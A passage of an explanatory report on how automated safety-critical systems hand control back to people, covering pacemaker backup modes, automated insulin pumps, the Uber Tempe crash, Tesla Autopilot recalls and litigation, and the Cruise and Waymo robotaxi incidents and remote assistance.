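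Both updates make Safety Mode less likely, but the notices describe no change to its settings. Hauser and colleagues found that the battery fault was the most common cause of Safety Mode but not the only one, so a dependent patient whose pacemaker resets for another reason would still get the same backup settings.

### One cycle of an automated insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can leave them confused or unconscious, sometimes within an hour. Too little lets acids called ketones build up over several hours, which can become life-threatening.

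Control-IQ, from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, is a widely used automated system that connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. According to Tandem's user guide, the pump receives a reading from under the skin every five minutes. It predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead, then adjusts the background insulin it delivers all day. The table gives its standard settings in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

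| Predicted glucose | Pump's response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Gives the preset rate |
| Above 160 | Increases it |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

Suppose the predicted glucose is 230 and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. Reaching the pump's target of 110 would take 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 units, if no earlier dose is still working. The pump gives only 60% of that, or about 1.4 units, which is sensible because insulin acts for hours and can't be removed. The wearer still has to enter meals into the pump, since food raises glucose faster than the automatic doses can lower it.

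Unlike a pacemaker in a patient who depends on it, an insulin pump has a temporary safe state. It can stop delivering insulin for an hour or two without much danger, but not all night.

### When the signal disappears

If glucose readings stop for about 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops adjusting the insulin dose and the pump returns to its preset background rate, capped at 3 units an hour. Automatic control resumes when the signal comes back.

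This is a much better fallback than Safety Mode because a doctor and patient chose the preset rate for that patient, who may have used it for years before automation, and the change is reversible. The preset rate can still be wrong at a particular moment. For example, if the pump has stopped insulin at 2 a.m. because glucose is falling and the signal then drops out, the pump restarts the insulin twenty minutes later, even though glucose may still be falling. Insulet's competing system, Omnipod 5, reduces this risk by using the lower of the preset rate and its own recent automatic rate.

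After that, the wearer has to check their blood glucose with a finger-prick meter, replace the sensor or eat something sugary, but they may be asleep when the alarm sounds.

For *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor*, Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005) filmed 20 children and teenagers as they slept wearing an early watch-style glucose monitor. The sleepers woke to 29% of individual alarms. Alarms often repeated, and the sleepers woke at some point during 66% of the episodes. Adults with modern devices may do better, and a parent may hear the alarm, but it would be unwise to assume that every alarm wakes someone.

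### Benefits, alarms and giving up

The case for automation is strong despite this weakness. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a sensor and an ordinary pump. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose.

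Nobody in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed dangerous ketone levels. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms, since 112 people for six months is only 56 years of use. Having no severe lows in that time is consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 19 years of use.

These benefits depend on people leaving the automation on. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people who started using that system, Medtronic's 670G. A third had stopped using its automatic mode within a year, and 62% of those who stopped gave sensor problems as the main reason. The 670G needed regular finger-prick checks for calibration and left automatic mode if the user didn't provide them.

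Newer systems require much less intervention from users. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) analysed data from 9,451 Control-IQ users, who spent a median of 94% of the year in automatic mode. This figure is probably higher than it would be for all users, because the analysis included only people with a full year of data, but the improvement over the 670G is too large to dismiss.

Lying on a glucose sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and produce a false low reading, so the alarm may wake someone whose glucose is normal. People who are often woken this way have good reason to turn the volume down, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "proceed" after frequent error messages, but they are then less likely to wake for a real low.

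### A sensor that reads falsely low

A missing signal is at least easy to detect. A wrong one can mislead the pump and the patient together.

In November 2025, the American company Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read falsely low for long periods. About 3 million of the affected sensors, all from one production line, had gone to the United States. Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. In the United States, there were 57 of these events and no deaths. Abbott told people to stop using affected sensors and offered free replacements.

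Someone who sees a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, and either will raise their real glucose. Some automated insulin pumps also use the Libre 3 Plus sensor. Such a pump would respond to the same reading by cutting insulin, and the patient would see a number on its screen that seemed to justify the cut. The same sensor fault can therefore mislead both the pump and the person who is supposed to take over from it.

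A finger-prick test can reveal a wrong sensor reading because it doesn't rely on the sensor. But the patient needs a reason to do one, such as feeling thirsty and sick while the screen shows low glucose. Early symptoms are easy to miss, and a sleeping patient won't notice them.

### Testing the backup and relying on the patient

A backup mode needs testing in the circumstances that will trigger it. For Safety Mode, that would mean running it on an old battery with high resistance to see how long it lasts, and recording from people during their daily activities to see whether signals from their muscles stop the pacing. Quick exercises in the clinic aren't enough, since Boston Scientific acknowledges that they don't reliably predict who will have the problem. Results for the few patients who depend on pacing should be reported separately, because an average over all patients would hide failures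 in this group.

It is also worth testing how anyone finds out that a pacemaker has switched to Safety Mode. A patient without remote monitoring may visit a clinic only once a year until the battery nears its end. If the switch happens between visits, the battery might run out before the next one.

A patient is a reasonable fallback when they will notice the alarm, the danger develops slowly and they have another way to check what is happening. A lost signal from a glucose sensor in the afternoon meets these conditions. The wearer has hours before high glucose becomes dangerous and can check their level with a finger-prick in a minute.

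Severe low blood glucose at night meets almost none of the conditions for a human takeover. It impairs thinking and can cause unconsciousness, so it can disable the person who is supposed to respond, and a better alarm won't help someone who has already passed out. The pump therefore has to cut insulin delivery before glucose falls too far, and it should default to the lower dose if it loses the sensor signal.

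## Uber's test car and Tesla's driver assistance, where a human must watch

The wearer of an insulin pump usually gets an alarm and an hour or more to respond. Someone supervising an automated car may have two seconds and no alarm, because the car often hasn't detected that anything is wrong.

### Who watches the road

SAE, the American standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in who watches the road and who takes over when the automation can't handle a situation.

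| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | The car | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for | The car | The car |

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2. Uber wanted its car to reach Level 4, but the software was unfinished, so an employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene, much as a Level 2 driver must.

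### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk, but the street was lit and the road was dry. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

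The software predicted each object's path from its type and earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep following the lane, and it treated unidentified objects as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
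| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would still have needed to track her continuously to predict her path, because it didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But the correct classification wasn't really necessary. She was moving across the road the whole time, and a line through her earlier positions would probably have shown that she was heading for the SUV's lane.

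At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second.

After that one second, the software followed another of Uber's rules. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but only if that would prevent the crash. If a crash was unavoidable, the software would sound an alert and slow the SUV gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator grabbed the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

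The delay probably mattered a great deal. When the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the woman. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the SUV might still have hit her even if it had braked immediately, but much more slowly.

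### How the safeguards relied on one another

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British closed-course test, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

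The factory braking was off because Uber's software was driving, and Uber's software did not brake because the operator was supposed to act. But her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. Her last look down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person because a new tablet made note-taking easier. The change also removed the colleague who might have spotted the pedestrian or objected to the television show.

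Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, so supervisors could have caught the phone use, but they rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, they had found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so Uber had good reason to expect more violations.

Several layers of protection were meant to keep the woman crossing the road safe, but almost all of them depended on one person paying attention. It would therefore have been wrong to multiply the layers' failure rates together.

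The NTSB thought an attentive operator would have saved the woman, and estimated that one would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin braking. This seems right for someone who is driving, but it is less certain for someone who is supervising, because Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misidentified something. Once the woman was in the part of the road where a driver would normally look, the operator had 1.9 seconds to brake. Waiting to see whether the car would react could easily take that long.

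The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. She had deliberately broken a rule, so it's reasonable to blame her. But the agency also found that humans are very bad at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable, much as Bainbridge had argued. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. A company that puts hundreds of people in that position should expect some of them to stop watching.

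Uber resumed testing nine months later at no more than 25 mph. It changed its radars' frequency so that the Volvo's own braking system could stay on, and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. Uber also phased out the one-second delay, let the software brake to make a crash less severe, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerted the operator if they looked away for a few seconds.

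### What Tesla asks of drivers

Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. FSD also follows a route, makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Tesla tells drivers using either system to stay attentive and intervene when necessary.

The older way to check a driver's attention is with a sensor that detects their hands turning the steering wheel slightly. Newer cars also have a camera in the cabin. If these checks indicate that the driver isn't paying attention, the car shows a warning, then escalates the warnings, and eventually switches the automation off.

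Hands on the wheel were poor evidence that a driver was paying attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* quotes 2022 findings by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, on Teslas that hit emergency vehicles or crashed at other first-responder scenes. The scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Four of those cars had given no attention warning. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, which was too late for the driver to take over.

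NHTSA later analysed 211 Autopilot crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of them, it could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59.

These numbers don't measure how often drivers fail as a fallback, because nobody counted the times a driver braked and avoided a crash. But they show that many of the failures weren't due to a lack of time. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that Autopilot drove well enough to make people trust it but did too little to keep them watching.

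### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, and sent them new software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes:

- larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y
- stricter attention checks just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
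- a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera
- an optional setting that makes an accidental tug on the wheel cancel the whole system.

The last change addresses a confusing feature of Autopilot. Normally, if the driver overrides the steering, the car stops steering but cruise control stays on. If the driver doesn't notice, the car may hold its speed while nobody steers it.

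Almost every recalled car had received the update by the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024, four months after the recall, the regulator opened a query into whether the update worked, because it had already found 20 crashes involving updated cars (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). Nine were collisions with something in the car's path, six were skids on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental steering override.

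Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't prove that the recall failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. To judge that, NHTSA would need the crash rates before and after the update, and it asked Tesla for the mileage to calculate them. More worryingly, when NHTSA tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. The setting that should prevent accidental overrides was also off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver who turned it on could turn it off again while driving.

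### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot went through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone, and Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

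Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when business groups and three states filed briefs supporting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The business groups object that the verdict would create a duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The states want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

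The main disagreement is about whether a manufacturer has to design for a driver who predictably stops paying attention. A distracted driver is clearly at fault, but the manufacturer also seems to bear some responsibility for the result if it knows that some drivers will get distracted and could cheaply make this less likely.

### Investigations of FSD

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars with FSD after reports that they had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. When a car approaches a red light without slowing, the driver has very little time to judge whether it is braking late or not braking at all.

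Another NHTSA investigation concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road. The cars should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In nine crashes, one of them fatal, FSD apparently failed to do this or warned the driver only just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla estimated that a later software update might have made a difference in three of them. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, covering about 3.2 million cars.

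This may be a common-cause failure, because low sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver. Radar works in glare and fog, so it would have been a more independent check, although it has its own weaknesses.

Reports of deaths continued in late 2026. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used partly redacted federal records to report three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

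A record that the system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash. Earlier in 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance, but the NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Redacting the records makes it much harder for outsiders to tell which crashes the system caused.

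### Tesla's safety figures

Autopilot looks very safe in Tesla's own figures. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.4 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with about one per million miles for Teslas without it and one per 700,000 miles for American cars in general.

The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that any car, with or without automation, crashes once in 4 million miles on highways and once in 1 million miles elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, cars using Autopilot will crash once in 3.1 million miles. If only 20% of other driving is on highways, cars without Autopilot will crash once in 1.2 million miles. Autopilot would look 2.6 times as safe even though it made no difference. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fair comparison has to use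 the same kinds of road.

The national average also includes older cars with fewer safety features. Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figure seems to include many milder ones. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids these two problems but not the first. In Tesla's favour, the company counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so switching off just beforehand doesn't improve the figures.

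Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together, so it could show that supervised automation is safe, but not that the car would be safe if the driver stopped supervising.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers from automated driving in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a phone or another device.

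At 45 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in 2.7 seconds, the average response time in the experiments. The operator in Tempe would have needed to brake within 1.9 seconds to stop short of the woman, so an average response would have been too late, though it might have made the impact less severe. The comparison is rough because many of the experiments gave people plenty of time and so didn't test how fast they could respond.

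The average may also make takeovers look easier than they are. Most of these experiments used simulators, where participants know that something is likely to happen. A quick response also isn't necessarily a good one. Designers have to allow for the slowest drivers too, and Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied more between drivers in conditions with a longer average, so a situation that slows drivers in general will slow some of them a lot.

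To respond faster, a driver must also realise that a response is needed. The drivers who crashed in the test-track experiment *Automation Expectation Mismatch* were looking straight at the obstacle, so an eye-tracking camera would have rated them as attentive. Eye tracking should help with drivers like the one in Tempe, who wasn't looking at the road, but it can't detect a driver who sees a stopped car and assumes that the automation will deal with it. Independent emergency braking would probably help those drivers more than another reminder.

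### Cars that give ten seconds' notice

A Level 3 car lets the driver look away from the road and alerts them when they need to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in December 2021, originally worked only in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The driver could watch a film but had to stay in the seat, ready to take over.

UN Regulation 157 normally requires ten seconds' notice, which is far longer than the average takeover in the experiments and gives the driver some time to look around before steering. But the car has to predict the problem that far ahead. In ten seconds it covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows. The long-range radar on Uber's test car could detect objects up to 180 metres away, or about five seconds ahead at 130 km/h. A Level 3 car can therefore give full notice of the end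 of a motorway, which is on its map, but not of a mattress lying in the road, for which it has to brake or swerve by itself.

The notice period is therefore no substitute for good emergency braking. With Autopilot, a hazard the driver doesn't notice can lead straight to a crash. The advantage of Level 3 is that if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops, so a driver who misses 1 request in 100 causes an unwanted stop instead of a collision. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, especially at night or just beyond a bend, and a driver who responds in time can usually find a safer place to stop.

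## Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, with human help at a distance

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so if it can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It can also request remote assistance. A person in an office then looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route, while the car continues to do its own steering and braking.

### The Cruise crash

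On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives times in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

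| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
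| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because even drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond.

Koopman (2024) is less forgiving in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The car was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for that possibility. The car had also sped up while she was crossing its own lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

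The dragging is harder to excuse than the collision. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised that they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The car drove on for these reasons:

1. To locate an impact, the software looked up where it had last tracked the object. The car's laser sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
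2. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, its instructions were to pull over in the outermost lane.
3. It was already in the outermost lane, which should have been good enough. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position.

The car eventually stopped because a wheel was slipping. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and the software treated the resulting uneven wheel speeds as a fault in the car. If it hadn't detected a fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

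Exponent found no failed part and no software fault that could have contributed to the incident. In Rushby's terms, the software wasn't perfect, though it may have been correct.

### Why pulling over did the harm

The term "minimal risk condition" covers only the state the car ends up in, not the drive to get there. Pulling over is usually sensible, but a car that has just hit someone and stopped is already in the safest state for that person. It should move only if its software can establish where the person is. Cruise's software could not, and it had no way of detecting that it could not. The poor view that hid the woman from the sensors also led the software to select the wrong response, so the fallback failed for the same reason as the main system.

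Remote staff might have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. One of them later described seeing the woman land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. This seems right, because a ten-second wait delays other drivers very little. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off quickly.

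Koopman also found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called an ambulance. A bystander phoned the emergency services two minutes after the crash.

### The end of Cruise

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had information about the dragging. The company briefed several regulators that day without mentioning it. Staff had planned to play the full video and answer questions, but internet problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The law firm found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. However, the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators.

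On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still in the same situation. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By January 2025 Cruise had gone out of business, according to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025).

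Koopman thinks poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. This is plausible, because the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging.

### How two rules sent Waymos past school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading American robotaxi operator. In the autumn of 2025, its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove past while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. American drivers generally have to wait until the signals are off, because children may be crossing.

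Waymo explained the cause in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. In August 2025 a software update changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new method, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
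4. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

Both features seem reasonable by themselves. A robotaxi should move if it is in front of a bus that is trying to pull out. According to Waymo, the rule had not caused this behaviour before the update, so engineers who tested only the new predictions could easily have missed the problem. Airbus similarly introduced the Qantas 72 flaw while fixing something else.

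The first known case was on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had counted more cases. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents in that city alone. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual hours for school bus pickup and drop-off. This would have been a simple way to narrow the cars' operational design domain until the fix was shown to work. But a Waymo was driving in Austin at 7:55 on a school morning in January, so the company had either refused the request or resumed driving during those hours.

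### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

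The car had behaved correctly until a human helped it. Any service that answers thousands of questions should expect some wrong answers.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether the connection was too slow. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo lets its overseas agents work without an American licence, but this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would have made little difference, because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out.

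Senator Markey's staff also ask, more usefully, why the car followed unsafe advice. Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject an agent's suggestions. But the car had requested help because the software couldn't settle the question itself, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer.

Waymo could make the design safer by requiring a second agent to confirm every "No" when the car asks whether a school bus's signals are on. A wrong "No" could lead the car to hit a child, while a wrong "Yes" makes it wait a little longer than necessary. If each agent is wrong 1 time in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 1 time in 10,000. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake.

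### Did the school bus recall work?

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether new software had solved their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

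The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and schools have been open for roughly nine months since. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate, about 82% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the true share is 55%, for example, the monthly rate fell by almost three quarters. The public version of NHTSA's filing doesn't show the total, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

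Even a large improvement would only partly solve the problem. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. The fix changed how the car ranks two goals, so it could not have prevented the incident on 12 January, when a remote agent gave the wrong answer. In its query, NHTSA will examine the causes as well as whether the fix was adequate.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo issued another recall in June 2026, covering nearly 3,900 robotaxis. In April and May, cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into areas where crews were working, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving.

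In November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California's freeways starting 11 November (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The restriction covers both the commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

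Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, three of which are outside California, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The DMV announced its restriction on 17 November and set no end date. Before the restriction is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Until then, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. On freeways, Waymo has therefore gone back to a supervised system like Uber's test car.

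Remote assistance is not much help with this kind of mistake. If the software doesn't recognise that a ramp is closed, nothing prompts the car to request help. By the time the car does, it may be among workers and machinery, where neither stopping nor continuing is clearly safe.

It's also worrying that three cars made the same mistake. Human drivers misread signs too, but their errors are usually independent. A fleet running identical software is vulnerable to common-cause failure, so if one car misreads a closure, every car that arrives after it may do the same. But Waymo can correct a mistake across its whole fleet within days, which nobody can do with human drivers.

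### How many people a fleet needs

A fleet can also overwhelm the people meant to help it. In December 2025 a major power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked other cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)). Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Senator Markey asked seven companies for that figure, and all refused to disclose it.

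An invented example shows how the numbers work. Suppose each of 3,000 cars requests help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds:

agents busy = 3,000 requests per hour × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds = 25

If the cars request help independently of one another, the number of busy agents will usually stay within about 10 of that average, so 70 agents would have plenty of spare time.

During a power cut, requests come in together because every car in the area meets dark traffic lights at once. If requests rise tenfold across the fleet, the cars need 250 agents. If there are only 70, they can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 21 minutes. It drives for 6 of those minutes and spends the other 15 waiting for help or getting it, so about 70% of the fleet is stopped at any moment.

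Even if the surge is limited to some cities and affects only 1,000 of the cars while the other 2,000 operate normally, the fleet still needs 100 agents.

Waymo could keep more staff on standby, but paying 180 extra people to wait for a rare emergency would be expensive. Some could be office staff with other jobs, but they would get little practice. It would be better to make the cars need less help, for example by having them treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as one where every driver must stop and take turns. A car that still can't continue should at least be able to clear the junction by itself. The same power cut might disable the mobile network, and then agents couldn't reach the cars, however many were on duty.

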